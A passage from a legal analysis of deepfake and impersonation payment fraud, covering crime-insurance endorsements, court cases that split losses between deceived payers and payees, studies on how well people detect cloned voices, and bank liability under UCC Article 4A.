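AI can also produce the face and voice of someone who does not exist, such as a newly hired treasury manager. The reasoning in Gore required a genuine existing relationship, so an invented manager would not count as an employee, and cover for the impersonation of an "employee" might not apply. The company could argue that the caller claimed to speak for the company itself, which is real. That argument is easier to make under the Rotary policy, because its list includes "you".

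### When the fraudster answers the call-back

A cloned voice does not by itself defeat call-back verification. A clerk who hangs up and dials the finance chief's number on file will ring the real finance chief's phone, however good the clone was. The fraudster must also redirect that call, perhaps by having the phone company transfer the number or by changing the entry in the company's directory.

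Cloning does remove a second safeguard. A clerk who knew the finance chief's voice could once catch a fraudster who had diverted the phone line, but the fraudster may now sound just like the finance chief.

Coverage depends on what the policy required the clerk to do. In Children's Place, an attempted call to a predetermined number would have been enough. The Rotary policy excludes new or changed payment instructions unless the company or its bank authenticates them by a "secondary method" in addition to the original one. That method must verify all the recipient's banking information, including the bank's name and the account number. The clause does not mention a phone number on file.

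| What happens after the fake video call | Children's Place condition | Rotary condition |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk phones a number the fraudster supplied, and the cloned voice confirms the account | Not met | Arguable |
| The fraudster phones the clerk in the cloned voice and confirms the account | Not met | Arguable, but weaker |
| The clerk phones the number on file, which the fraudster has diverted, and the cloned voice confirms the account | Met | Probably met |
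| The clerk leaves a voicemail at the number on file, and the fraudster happens to phone soon afterward and confirms the account | Arguable | Arguable |
| The real finance chief answers and approves the payment without checking the account number | Probably met | Not met |

The arguable results depend on whether a check counts if the fraudster was on the other end, which the policy wording does not settle. An insurer would argue that hearing the same impostor twice is not a secondary method of authentication. The company would reply that it used a different channel and that, as in Children's Place, the check does not have to expose the fraud.

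In *AI Deepfake*, the bank Citi recommends "independent out-of-band verification", meaning a check through a separate channel from the one that carried the request. It also advises that nobody should have sole authority to pay, and that urgent payments should go through the normal controls. The verification has to be independent as well as separate, because two approvers who attend the same fake meeting have seen the same false evidence.

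An older method, a secret agreed in advance, would work better when a phone line has been diverted. Crown Bank's crime policy referred to "Tested" messages, which carried a key agreed between the bank and its customer. A code word does the same job in a phone call, because cloning a voice does not reveal the word. It works only if staff keep it secret and ask for it, and an employee may be reluctant to challenge someone who looks and sounds like the boss.

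Insurers may start to ask about detection software too. Zoom launched a deepfake detector for live meetings on 10 March 2026, according to Thiel's *Deepfakes Put Insurers in Deep Water*. A saved alert could help a company prove that a face was synthetic. But if the clerk saw the alert and paid anyway, the insurer would have an argument much like the one in the Principle Solutions dissent about the ignored bank warning.

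### Insurance that mentions deepfakes

Some insurers now explicitly cover deepfakes, but only some of this coverage reimburses stolen money. Coalition sells two endorsements that a buyer could easily confuse.

Coalition's Affirmative AI Endorsement, announced in March 2024, does cover stolen money (Coalition, 2024). In the Rotary policy, it extends "funds transfer fraud" to instructions sent "through the use of deepfakes or any other artificial intelligence technology". Under that wording, the clerk's company would not have to argue about whether a video call is an electronic instruction.

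The policy's basic definition also avoids much of the dispute in Taylor & Lieberman. It covers instructions sent either to the company or to its bank. "Knowledge or consent" refers to whether the impostor sent the instruction without the company's knowledge or consent, so the clerk's knowledge of the wire should not defeat the claim.

The endorsement leaves the other restrictions in place, because it applies "subject to the terms above". The company must still satisfy the impersonation and authentication requirements. The Rotary district's policy also caps cover for this kind of loss at C$125,000, a quarter of its C$500,000 limit. If the policy in the running case had the same limits in US dollars, the insurer would pay at most $125,000 of the $900,000.

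Coalition (2026) included an endorsement with the same name in a policy for Barton-upon-Humber Town Council in England. The cap was £62,500, again a quarter of the policy limit, but the policy listed no endorsement requiring authentication. The conditions for keeping Coalition's deepfake cover can therefore differ between customers.

Coalition (2025) announced a separate Deepfake Response Endorsement in December. It pays for a forensic report on a suspected deepfake, legal work to get the deepfake taken down, and a public relations firm. Coalition's examples include a fake video of a chief executive making inflammatory remarks. None of the announced benefits reimburses a stolen payment.

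The endorsement provides up to $250,000 at no extra premium (Jones, 2026, *Coalition Adds Deepfake Response Endorsement*). It does not insure any part of the $900,000 wire, though a finance director who heard only that summary could reasonably think it did. If a private call counts as a deepfake event, the forensic report might still help the company prove a claim under another clause.

Chubb's endorsement is older and simpler. Chubb (2014) announced cover of up to $250,000 per occurrence for payments that employees were tricked into making "through email, telephone, letter or other means". There was no annual aggregate limit, so one fraud would not use up the cover for the next. The announcement mentioned only fake vendors and clients, but Chubb's *Social Engineering Fraud Coverage for Crime Insurance* now also lists executive impersonation.

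Chubb's published descriptions of this endorsement make no specific promise about AI, although Thiel describes it as targeted cover for deepfakes. Chubb included the telephone and "other means" in 2014, so the endorsement covers a cloned voice if the form a customer buys is as broad as the announcement. Chubb also cites deepfakes as a growing exposure and offers crime policyholders a discount on a platform for checking the identity of businesses they pay.

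BOXX Insurance, part of Zurich, joined the market in July 2026, promising cover for AI and deepfake events involving social engineering and security failures (BOXX Insurance, 2026). Its head of underwriting mentioned "misdirecting payments without an actual breach", which strongly suggests that the cover includes stolen money. The announcement gave no policy wording and no cap for this kind of loss. BOXX also offers to restore the policy's overall limit after each incident. That could help a company hit twice in a year, but how much it helps a deceived payer depends on whether any social engineering sublimit is restored too.

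| Product | Does it pay for stolen money? | Published cap |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition, Affirmative AI Endorsement | Yes, if the other conditions are met | C$125,000 and £62,500 in the two policies |
| Coalition, Deepfake Response Endorsement | No, only for response services | $250,000 |
| Chubb, Social Engineering Fraud Endorsement | Yes | $250,000 per occurrence at launch |
| BOXX, AI endorsement | Apparently | None announced |

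These endorsements could hurt companies that do not have them, because an insurer might argue that deepfakes would not need their own clause if an ordinary policy covered them. The Fifth Circuit reasoned in a similar way in Mississippi Silicon when it compared one cover with another. The policyholder could answer that insurers add such clauses "just to clarify coverage", as an industry source put it in Risk & Insurance's *Fake Buffett, Real Reputation Risk*.

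Coalition's announcement of its 2024 endorsement supports both sides. Coalition described the endorsement as a way to "clarify what is covered", but also wrote that the new language "expands the trigger" for funds transfer fraud. A court should give the announcement little weight either way and read the policy the company bought. If that policy covers instructions by telephone, the word "telephone" does not suggest that the voice must be human.

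### Do crime and cyber policies exclude AI fraud?

Recamara (2026) reports in *BOXX Insurance adds affirmative AI and deepfake coverage to Cyberboxx Business policy* that several insurers began excluding deepfake fraud from standard social engineering cover on 1 January 2026. If this is true, it would matter more to deceived companies than any of the new endorsements, but Recamara does not name the insurers or quote an exclusion.

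The anonymous blog Smart Insurance AI (2026) makes a similar claim but names three forms, CG 40 47, CG 40 48 and CG 35 08. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording that many American insurers use, introduced them in January 2026. The exclusions are real, but "CG" marks them as general liability forms. General liability insurance mainly covers claims that other people bring against a company for injury or damage. It does not repay a company's own stolen money, so an AI exclusion there does not reduce the cover that the clerk's employer has for the theft.

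Bennett and King also report that exclusions for AI-generated content are spreading in general liability and specialty insurance. They make the point while discussing defamation and intellectual property claims, which are again claims by others. (Such exclusions may matter a good deal to AI developers.)

The claim about crime and cyber policies is therefore unproven. It could be correct, because many cyber insurers write their own forms and do not publish them. News reports about a trend don't show what a particular policy excludes, so a company renewing its policy should ask for the full list of endorsements and search it for "artificial intelligence", "synthetic" and "deepfake".

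If an insurer added a broad exclusion for loss "arising out of" AI to a crime policy, the exclusion would remove much of the social engineering cover the company had paid for. Courts often read "arising out of" to require only a loose connection. Fraudsters now use AI to research their targets and draft their emails, so an insurer could try to apply the exclusion even to an ordinary email fraud with no cloned voice.

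An insurer relying on an AI exclusion would have to prove that AI was involved, which could be hard if nobody recorded the call. Under an endorsement that covers only deepfakes, the company would have to prove it instead, with the same difficulty. A clause like Chubb's, which covers deception by "other means", avoids this dispute. The company would have to show that an impostor gave the order, but not whether the voice came from software or a human mimic.

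## When payer and payee are both deceived

A company that pays a fake supplier may end up in a dispute with the real one, in addition to its insurance claim. The real supplier has delivered the goods and still wants its money, while the company thinks it has already paid. This would not happen in the running case, because the payment ordered by the fake finance chief was not for a real debt. But fraudsters often divert payments for genuine debts, and a court may then have to decide which of the two victims bears the loss.

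Beau Townsend Ford, an Ohio dealership, agreed to sell twenty Ford Explorers to Don Hinds Ford in Indiana for $736,225.40. According to the Sixth Circuit's *Beau Townsend Ford Lincoln v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a hacker had broken into the Beau Townsend sales manager's email account several weeks earlier. The hacker set the account to hide Don Hinds's emails in the deleted items folder and copy them to a Gmail address. The hacker could then answer some as the manager and pass the harmless ones back to him. When Don Hinds offered a check, the hacker asked for a wire instead, citing "some tax related procedures". Don Hinds wired the money and collected the cars. Within a week, the real manager phoned to ask about the check.

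### Is the debt still unpaid?

The trial judge found that both dealers had been careless, but ordered Don Hinds to pay again because Beau Townsend had never received payment. Under this reading of contract law, a buyer who sends the money to an impersonator has not paid the seller, even if the impersonation was convincing.

A federal judge in Maryland took the same view in Jay Worch, a 2024 dispute between a contractor and its subcontractor. The contractor still owed the money even though the subcontractor's security lapse may have been to blame, according to ConsensusDocs, which publishes standard construction contracts. The contract made payment depend on finished work, a lien release and money from the project's owner, and all three conditions had been met. It did not specify a payment method or any cybersecurity duties.

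The contract view is predictable and avoids a trial over whose mailbox the thief used. Its weakness is that a seller whose poor security let the thief in bears none of the loss.

The Sixth Circuit called the trial judge's approach "overly simplistic" and ordered a trial on fault. It relied partly on a 1945 Ohio case in which a parking lot operator had closed the lot and blocked the entrance with a log. A seventeen-year-old got in, posed as the attendant, took a regular customer's keys and crashed her car. The Ohio court held that the operator could be liable if its carelessness had made the boy look like its attendant and the customer had reasonably trusted him. By analogy, a seller that leaves its email open to a hacker might have to honor the hacker's instructions. The Sixth Circuit was unsure whether Ohio courts still accepted this reasoning, because some later cases required the business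 to have known about the impostor or presented him as its agent.

### A rule borrowed from forged checks

Most courts that reject the pure contract view start from section 3-404 of the Uniform Commercial Code, often called the impostor rule, which deals with checks. Suppose an impostor persuades a company to write a check to a supplier, signs the supplier's name on the back and cashes it. A bank that pays on a forged signature normally bears the loss. But section 3-404 makes the signature effective in favor of a bank that pays in good faith, so the loss falls on the company that wrote the check. The reason given in the official commentary is that this company "is in the best position to avoid the fraud".

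There is an exception when whoever pays or accepts the check fails to use ordinary care. The party bearing the loss can then recover from them to the extent that the failure contributed to the loss. For a business, ordinary care means following the reasonable commercial standards of its area and trade. The Code does not list particular precautions and leaves a judge or jury to decide whether ordinary care was used.

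Courts have extended this rule from checks to wires and from banks to trading partners. They have also drawn two tests from it. The first puts the whole loss on the party in the best position to prevent the fraud, and the second divides the loss according to fault. If a buyer sent a $900,000 payment to an impersonator and was 70% to blame, it would owe the seller another $900,000 under the first test but $630,000 under the second. The Sixth Circuit used both formulations in Beau Townsend. In the cases below, the judges who made a final allocation put the whole loss on one side.

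### The warning signs judges have counted

In Arrow Truck, a 2015 decision, a federal judge in Florida became one of the first to borrow the rule. Arrow agreed to buy twelve trucks from Top Quality for $570,000 and received the same wiring instructions it had used before. Hackers who had broken into both companies' email accounts then sent "updated" instructions from Top Quality's account. Arrow followed them, and Top Quality kept the trucks.

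The judge found that neither side had handled its email negligently, and he assigned no fault to the seller. He put the loss on Arrow because it had two conflicting sets of instructions and did not ask the seller which was right. He noted that the false set named a "different beneficiary, different bank, different location" (quoted in the Cleveland Metropolitan Bar Association's *You've Been Hacked! Now Who's Liable?*, 2021).

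In Beau Townsend, there was evidence against both dealers. Don Hinds had accepted a switch from check to wire and had paid a Texas account in the name of "K.B. Key Logistics LLC", supposedly doing business as Beau Townsend Ford. Another dealer buying Explorers from Beau Townsend also received false instructions, became suspicious and contacted the seller, which suggests that a careful buyer could have stopped the fraud. But the hacker had used Beau Townsend's email system, and Beau Townsend's manager had not noticed that Don Hinds's messages now came from a different address. The trial judge also criticized Beau Townsend for reacting slowly, but its first warning came after the wires, so the delay could only have reduced the chance of recovering the money. The dealers settled, according to the Cleveland Metropolitan Bar Association, so no court weighed this evidence.

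Thomas v. Corbyn, decided in May 2025, was the first published California appeal on the question. A restaurant company had agreed to pay Brian Thomas $475,000 to settle an injury claim. A week after Thomas's lawyers returned the signed agreement, someone posing as their office administrator asked for a wire transfer instead of a check. The company's lawyer tried the phone number in the email and got a failure message, but continued by email, according to the law firm WSHB. The company's side also spoke by phone with the impostor's associate, who posed as the "Head of Finance" at Thomas's law firm, according to Proskauer, another law firm.

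The judges counted these signs against the restaurant's side:

- The wire instructions left out Thomas's name and the client trust account that the settlement agreement required.
- The two sides had expected payment by check.
- The impostor's email address differed slightly from the real one.
- The phone number did not work.
- Two copies of the same request arrived within minutes.

The judges counted nothing against Thomas. The restaurant argued that the thief must have hacked his lawyers, but the judges thought this speculative, since someone could have learned of the settlement from an overheard conversation. According to Legal Newsline, they also held that the loss could fall on the better-placed side even if neither side was negligent, as the trial judge had found. That holding goes further than the exception in section 3-404, which requires a failure of ordinary care.

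The payer had a more sympathetic case in *Yangtze RR Fasteners Internatl. USA, Inc. v. Ohio Valley Trackwork, Inc* (2026), decided by the Ohio Court of Appeals. According to the law firm Reminger, it appears to be the first Ohio appeal on this kind of loss between contracting parties. Ohio Valley Trackwork had bought railroad parts from Yangtze for many years and always paid by check. In December 2021, Yangtze's real owner asked Ohio Valley to cancel a check and pay electronically. Ohio Valley then received an email from the owner's exact address with details of an account at a New Mexico bank. It wired $44,806.70 to that account, and Yangtze sued for the $40,000 still unpaid on one order.

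The trial judge ruled for Ohio Valley, partly because several people at Yangtze could use the owner's email account. The appeals judges reversed. They accepted that Ohio Valley might reasonably have missed some discrepancies in the emails, but not the name on the account, "Lucille A Tierney DBA Yangtze Railroad Materials". Nobody at Ohio Valley had heard of her. Yangtze was in Maryland, not New Mexico, and the email referred to a promise to wire the money, though Ohio Valley had made no such promise. The judges said Ohio Valley should "at a minimum" have called Yangtze. They did not count the shared email account against Yangtze, because nobody had shown that it contributed to the fraud.

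The decision supports the best-position rule less strongly than it first appears to. Yangtze had not challenged the rule, so the judges assumed it applied, but warned that its adoption in Ohio was not "a foregone conclusion". Ohio Valley did not file a brief.

### When does the payee's carelessness count?

Courts have rarely held a payee's poor security against it. In the Sixth Circuit's *Schultz Excavating & Asphalt v. Smyrna Ready Mix Concrete, LLC* (2025), Smyrna mailed checks worth $267,658.50 to an impostor in Florida. The trial judge thought it commercially unreasonable for Schultz, the payee, to run its business through a Yahoo account with shared passwords. But nobody could prove how the impostor had got in, so Smyrna bore the whole loss for failing to call Schultz. Two months before the impostor first wrote to Smyrna, Schultz's bookkeeper had received a similar email supposedly from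 Smyrna, phoned Smyrna, and learned that the email was fake.

A buyer may bear the loss even with proof that an impostor hacked the seller's email. Living Fuel, the buyer in the Fifth Circuit's *Progressive Laboratories, Incorporated v. Living Fuel, Incorporated* (2026), lost on those facts. After receiving an oddly phrased email with typing errors, it had wired $130,159.35 to an out-of-state account labeled as a "hedge fund", although the seller had always accepted checks.

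The payee's side did lose in Bile, a 2016 Virginia case about a $63,000 settlement. The payee's lawyer received an email asking him to have the money sent to a London bank, checked with his client, learned that the email was fake and deleted it. Two days later the hacker sent similar instructions from the lawyer's own account to the payer's lawyers, who followed them. The judge found that the payer's lawyers had used ordinary care, even though they had agreed by phone that same day to send a check. A court applying Thomas might well criticize them for following the emailed instructions despite that agreement. Bile was different because the payee's lawyer knew a thief was after the money and did not warn the payer's lawyers.

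### Which signs would a good fake remove?

| Warning sign | Counted against the payer in | Could AI remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors or odd phrasing | Progressive Laboratories | Yes, easily |
| Altered email address | Thomas | Not by itself, but the fraudster could phone instead |
| Phone number that does not work | Thomas | A cloned voice could answer a working number |
| Conflicting or duplicate instructions | Arrow Truck, Thomas | Partly, since a caller could explain them |
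| Switch from check to wire | Thomas, Progressive Laboratories | No, but a familiar voice could make it seem normal |
| Strange account name or distant bank | Arrow Truck, Yangtze, Progressive Laboratories | No, since the thief still needs an account |

Some of the most damaging signs concerned the bank account, and a better impersonation would not remove them. A thief might avoid them by opening an account in a name very close to the supplier's. The remaining sign would then be the change in the supplier's bank details.

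Better fakes also weaken the payer's case against the payee. A hacked mailbox suggests that the payee could have done more, but a fraudster can clone a voice from a public talk without any lapse by the payee. If the fraudster knew the details of an unpaid invoice, that would still suggest a leak, but the payer would have to prove where it happened.

### Can people hear the difference?

A payer might argue that it did check, because a clerk recognized the supplier's voice. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested how reliable such recognition is. They cloned the voices of 220 people with a commercial tool from ElevenLabs and played short clips to 604 listeners in two experiments.

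In the first, 304 listeners heard two clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other a clone of that speaker, the median listener answered "same" 83% of the time. The figure was 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11% for two real people with similar voices. Listeners could therefore tell people apart fairly well but usually accepted a clone as the person it copied.

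The other 300 listeners heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They mistook 39.2% of the clones for real voices and 32.6% of the real voices for clones, compared with an average of 50% for guessing.

These error rates make listening a poor fraud check. Suppose that one in ten callers who ask a company to change a supplier's bank details is a fraudster with a cloned voice. If a clerk performs like these listeners and judges a caller to be real, the chance of fraud falls only from 10% to about 6%:

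*(0.10 × 0.392) ÷ (0.10 × 0.392 + 0.90 × 0.674) ≈ 0.06.*

The clerk would also wrongly suspect a third of the genuine suppliers.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that listeners were even worse at detecting clones. Fifty listeners judged 40 real voices and a clone of each. They labeled 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices as human, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a repeat with 50 listeners and some less convincing AI voices added, the figures were 70% and 72%. The researchers had removed breaths, hesitations and background noise from both the real and cloned recordings, which probably made the task harder than it would be on a normal phone call.

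Neither experiment closely matches a clerk talking to a supplier of twenty years. The listeners did not know the speakers, and a familiar voice might be harder to fake. But they were concentrating on the voices, and nobody was pressing them to pay an invoice. Both teams used cloning tools available by early 2025, so current clones are probably more convincing.

Barrington and colleagues found that listeners did better with longer and unscripted clips, and suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions. This may help a little, but the "unscripted" clones were recordings made from transcripts of real answers, so the experiment did not test a live fraudster who can improvise.

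### Do better fakes excuse the payer?

The payer's best argument is that ordinary care does not require perfection. Judges have usually blamed payers for missing obvious signs of fraud, and the Ohio judges excused discrepancies that a reasonable person might overlook. If the caller sounds like the supplier, knows the invoice and gives a plausible account name, the payer's clerk has missed very little. The Sixth Circuit read Michigan's version of section 3-404 to mean that a payer who honestly mistakes an impostor for the payee owes the payee nothing unless the payer was careless. On that reading, a convincing enough impersonation could leave the supplier with the loss.

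The seller can answer that the same evidence shows why the clerk should not have relied on the voice. Once businesses know that people can't reliably detect clones, recognizing a caller's voice is no longer much of a precaution. A request to change bank details is reason enough to call a number already on file, however genuine the request sounds. The trial judge in Schultz called this "a very, very simple fix". The call takes a few minutes, and the payments in these cases ranged from about $45,000 to $736,000. Some insurers require this call as a condition of cover.

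I find the seller's argument stronger when bank details change.

As fakes improve, an independent check becomes more valuable, and only the payer can make one before the money leaves. A company paying a supplier for the first time, with no phone number on file, can get one from an independent source. The judges in Thomas suggested using the state bar's website to check a lawyer's details.

The payer has the better argument if the clerk called the number on file but the fraudster had diverted the supplier's line, because the clerk took the precaution these courts ask for. The supplier may also be better placed to notice that its calls have stopped. A supplier that knows someone is cloning its staff's voices should warn its customers, or it risks the result in Bile.

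Suppose the company in the running case really owes a supplier $900,000, and its clerk pays a fraudster who phoned in the cloned voice of the supplier's controller. If the clerk made no independent check, the company probably has to pay again under both the contract view and the impostor rule. If the clerk called the number on file and reached the fraudster, the company still has to pay again under the contract view but could avoid a second payment under the impostor rule.

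Trading partners can reduce this uncertainty by naming an account in their contract and agreeing that no change takes effect until the payer confirms it by calling a listed number. In a note on the Prosper Florida case, the law firm Andrews Myers (2026) warns that without a specific contractual duty about payment instructions, a general appeal to good faith will not stop a court from asking who was at fault. It adds that one call to a known number can materially change how a court divides the blame, even if nobody reads out the account number digit by digit. The payer should still read it out to guard against fraud, because a supplier who only confirms that payment is due may not realize that the account is wrong.

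## Bank liability for business payments

A company that cannot recover a stolen payment from its insurer or its trading partner may turn to the banks that moved the money. For business payments in the United States, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code usually decides that claim. Its drafters were working in 1989, when wires between banks and businesses already exceeded a trillion dollars a day and judges had no settled law for them. They wrote detailed rules so that banks and customers could predict their losses and insure against them. (A separate federal statute covers most electronic payments by consumers.)

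### Four questions

Three consecutive sections do most of the work. In New York's version, which the state senate publishes online, they are section 4A-202, *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* (2026), section 4A-203, *Unenforceability of Certain Verified Payment Orders*, and section 4A-204, *Refund of Payment and Duty of Customer to Report With Respect* (2018). A court can treat them as a series of questions:

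| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Did the customer authorize the order, or does agency law bind the customer to it? (4A-202) | Customer bears the loss | Go to 2 |
| 2. Had the bank and customer agreed on a security procedure, and was it commercially reasonable? (4A-202) | Go to 3 | Bank bears the loss |
| 3. Can the bank prove that it followed the procedure and the customer's recorded instructions, and acted in good faith? (4A-202) | Go to 4 | Bank bears the loss |
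| 4. Can the customer prove that the thief did not exploit its staff, systems or information? (4A-203) | Bank bears the loss | Customer bears the loss |

The first question depends on agency law, which governs when one person's acts bind another. The Eighth Circuit has said that banks can rarely use agency law to hold a customer responsible for a fraudulent order, because the bank sees only a message on a screen and cannot tell who sent it. That is true when a hacker logs in as the customer. But when an impostor deceives a clerk, a real employee has sent the order, and the answer to the first question will usually decide the case.

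If nobody at the company authorized the order, the bank can still charge the company if it shows that it used a commercially reasonable security procedure. A judge, not a jury, decides whether the procedure met that standard, considering the customer's wishes, the size, type and frequency of its usual orders, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers use. According to the official commentary, the procedure need not be the best available, because the aim is to make banks take reasonable precautions and "not to make them insurers against fraud".

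A procedure also counts as reasonable if the customer chose it after refusing one that was reasonable for that customer, and agreed in a record to be bound by orders the bank accepted under the chosen procedure.

On the fourth question, the company has to prove that the order was not caused by anyone it had trusted with payments, or by anyone who got into its systems or obtained helpful information from a source it controlled. It does not matter "whether the customer was at fault", so a company that took every sensible precaution against a virus can still lose.

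If the bank bears the loss, section 4A-204 requires it to refund the money with interest. A customer that carelessly fails to report the fraud within a reasonable time, at most 90 days after notice of the payment, loses only the interest. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 4-A-505*, a customer that doesn't object within a year of that notice also loses the refund.

### Almost a hundred wires in a few hours

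The best-known cases on these questions involve stolen logins. In January 2009, an employee of Experi-Metal, a metalworking company in Michigan, entered the company's banking details on a fake website. Thieves then sent almost 100 wires from its Comerica Bank account within a few hours, according to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2011). The company said it had requested only two wires in the previous two years (KrebsOnSecurity, 2010).

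JPMorgan Chase noticed suspicious money arriving and warned Comerica about four hours after the fraud began. Comerica blocked the account but did not log the thieves out, and they sent another 15 wires worth nearly $50,000 (*Court says Comerica Bank must pay after customer is hacked*, Computerwoche). The thieves took more than $1.9 million in all (*Bank ACH Fraud Victims Get Mixed Rulings*, Eric Goldman's blog). Comerica recovered all but $561,399.

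According to a lawyer who spoke to KrebsOnSecurity (2011), the judge held before trial that Comerica's security was commercially reasonable because Experi-Metal had agreed in a contract that it was. That reasoning is doubtful, because Section 4A-202 lists the factors a judge must weigh and mostly forbids the parties to change its rules by agreement. A customer's agreement to be bound makes a procedure reasonable only if the customer first refused an adequate one.

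At trial in 2011, the judge found that Comerica had followed its security procedure, according to Dickinson Bradshaw's *Phishing for answers* (2011). The bank still lost because it had to prove it had acted in good faith and did not, the law firm Alston & Bird explains. The judge thought a bank "dealing fairly with its customer" would have stopped the wires sooner. Comerica had allowed $5 million of overdrafts on an account that usually held nothing.

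### A risk score that nobody read

The First Circuit decided *Patco Constr. Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank* (2012) on the second question. Patco, a small builder in Maine, used online banking mainly to pay its staff on Fridays, always from the same office computers. Its largest payroll payment had been $36,634.74. In May 2009, thieves used an employee's password and the answers to her security questions to order six payments totaling $588,851.26. The bank blocked or recovered some of the money, but Patco still lost $345,444.43.

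The bank had bought software that scored each transaction for risk from 0 to 1,000. Patco's payments normally scored between 10 and 214, while the thieves' first order scored 790. A score above 750 was supposed to trigger the security questions as an extra check. But the bank had lowered a separate dollar threshold, so any payment over $1 also triggered them.

Patco's staff therefore had to type the answers every time they sent money, although the questions were meant as an extra check on suspicious payments. A thief who had secretly installed software to record their typing would soon capture the answers along with the password. Bank staff did not read the risk scores or phone Patco about the strange orders, and Patco learned of the fraud from notices sent by post.

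The judges held that these failures together made the procedure commercially unreasonable. They noted that many banks already used tokens (devices that generate one-time passwords) and that others phoned customers about unusual orders. They also thought that using one threshold for every customer did not account for the size and regularity of Patco's payments.

The judges sent the case back instead of ruling for Patco outright, because it was unclear whether a customer has duties of its own when the bank's security is inadequate. They dismissed Patco's negligence claim because Article 4A already sets the bank's duty of care, but let the company's claims for breach of contract and fiduciary duty continue.

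### The customer that refused a second approver

In March 2010, a thief stole $440,000 from Choice Escrow, a Missouri company that held money for property buyers, and wired it to Cyprus. A virus had given the thief an employee's password and let the thief imitate her computer, which got past the bank's device check.

The bank, BancorpSouth, had offered "dual control", which requires a second employee to log in separately and approve each wire. Choice had signed a waiver declining it. Four months before the theft, a Choice executive forwarded a warning about this kind of fraud and asked whether the bank could limit foreign wires. The bank said it could not, and recommended dual control again. The executive refused because a colleague was often alone in the office.

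In *Choice Escrow and Land Title, LLC v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014), the Eighth Circuit noted that this colleague was not allowed to send wires anyway, and that the two employees who were could have approved each other's orders hours apart. Dual control was therefore reasonable for Choice, which had accepted the risk by refusing it. The court also revived the bank's claim for legal fees under its contract with Choice, so a customer in this position may lose more than the stolen money.

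Choice argued that reasonable security must include a person checking each order for anything odd. The judges rejected this as a general rule, accepting evidence that such reviews were impractical for a bank with about 400,000 checking customers. The ruling is compatible with Patco, where the bank only had to review orders its own software had already flagged, a far smaller job than checking every order.

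The two decisions are harder to reconcile with Experi-Metal. The Eighth Circuit held that good faith concerns how a bank carries out its agreed procedure, and that little is left to examine if the procedure runs automatically. A bank that gives its staff no discretion is therefore fairly safe on good faith. The court distinguished Experi-Metal because of the enormous overdrafts in that case. Under this reasoning, a customer whose wires were unusual but not absurd would have to challenge the procedure itself.

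### The bank that received the money

A company may have better reason to blame the bank at the other end, where the thief's account was. (Article 4A's terms are confusing here. The "receiving bank" is usually the payer's own bank, because it receives the order, and the bank that takes in the money is the "beneficiary's bank".)

*Studco Building Systems US, LLC v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union*, which the Fourth Circuit decided in 2025, arose from an ordinary supplier fraud. In October 2018 Studco, a metal fabricator in New York, received an email saying that its supplier Olympic Steel had changed banks. The sender's address ended in "Olysteel.net" instead of "Olysteel.com", and the new account was at a small credit union in Virginia, though Olympic was in Ohio. Studco sent four payments totaling $558,868.71 to the new account without checking the change, and later paid Olympic again.

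The payments listed Olympic Steel as the recipient, but the account number belonged to Lesa Taylor. She had answered a job advertisement and apparently believed she was handling money for a real estate business. For each deposit, the credit union's software logged a warning that the names did not match. The software produced hundreds or thousands of warnings a day, and nobody read the ones about Taylor's account until Studco reported the fraud.

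The trial judge concluded that reasonable routines would have exposed the mismatch at the first payment, and ordered the credit union to repay the whole sum. The Fourth Circuit reversed. Under section 4A-207, a bank that "does not know" that the name and number identify different people may rely on the number and "need not determine" whether the two match. The court held that knowledge means what an individual employee actually knew, not what the credit union could have discovered.

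*Fourth Circuit Limits Beneficiary Bank Liability in BEC Schemes, Requires Actual Knowledge* (Hardy, Phillips and colleagues, 2025), written by lawyers from a firm that defends banks, describes this protection as depending on "commercially reasonable" systems. That is more than the court required, since it said a bank has no duty to adopt reasonable routines for finding mismatched names.

Judge Wynn agreed with the result but not with the finding that there was no evidence anyone knew of the mismatch. After the first two payments, Taylor had tried to send two wires overseas, which set off a federal sanctions alert. A compliance manager opened an investigation and looked at the account's history. Two more payments from Studco then arrived, worth over $150,000. Wynn wrote that a court could infer someone had seen the mismatch by then.

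In his view, Studco would still have lost because it had sued the wrong bank. Article 4A's refund rules let each sender recover only from the bank it paid. If the credit union had known of the mismatch, Studco's bank, JPMorgan Chase, would not have had to pay the credit union, and Studco would not have had to pay Chase. Studco could then have sought a refund from Chase, and Chase from the credit union. Most courts that have considered the question agree that a payer can seek this refund only from its own bank, though the Fourth Circuit majority did not decide it.

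### Does the rule reward not looking?

Suppose two credit unions receive the same misdirected payments. At one, an employee reads the warnings each morning and sees that money meant for Olympic Steel is going to Lesa Taylor, while nobody at the other opens the file. If both accept the next payment, only the first has the knowledge that could make it liable. Under Wynn's reasoning, the credit union in the actual case might have lost its protection because it investigated.

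The Fourth Circuit reasoned that banks handle too many payments to investigate every mismatched name without making payments slower and more expensive. The Automated Clearing House, which carried Studco's payments, handles over 33 billion transfers a year, and banks credit accounts by number without anyone reading the names. The credit union's software flagged a missing initial as readily as a completely different name. According to the official commentary, the loss is not unfair to the payer, who dealt with the impostor and supplied the wrong number.

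This is a good argument against having a person read every warning, but software can now pick out the most serious ones. It can distinguish a minor mismatch, such as "Robert Smith Jr." and "Robert Smith", from a payment meant for a steel company that is going into an individual's account. Ocean Bank, the bank in Patco, already had software that ranked payments by risk in 2009, although nobody used the results. A bank could automatically hold the few worst mismatches above a certain sum without delaying other payments.

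However, the court could hardly have imposed that duty itself, given the words "need not determine" in the rule. Legislators or payment networks would have to change the rule, perhaps by adopting confirmation-of-payee schemes, which compare the payee's name and account number before the payer sends the money.

A payer may have another argument if the bank suspected fraud rather than a mismatched name. In Regions Bank, a 2003 case discussed in the First Circuit's Patco opinion, the Eleventh Circuit refused to let banks use Article 4A as a "shield for fraudulent activity". The court's reasoning also covered a bank that "should know" a thief had obtained the money by fraud, a lower bar than the actual knowledge Studco had to prove. But the Eleventh Circuit later rejected a duty to check names against account numbers, so Regions Bank probably helps only a payer with evidence that the bank did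 something worse than leave warnings unread.

### A cloned voice phones the bank

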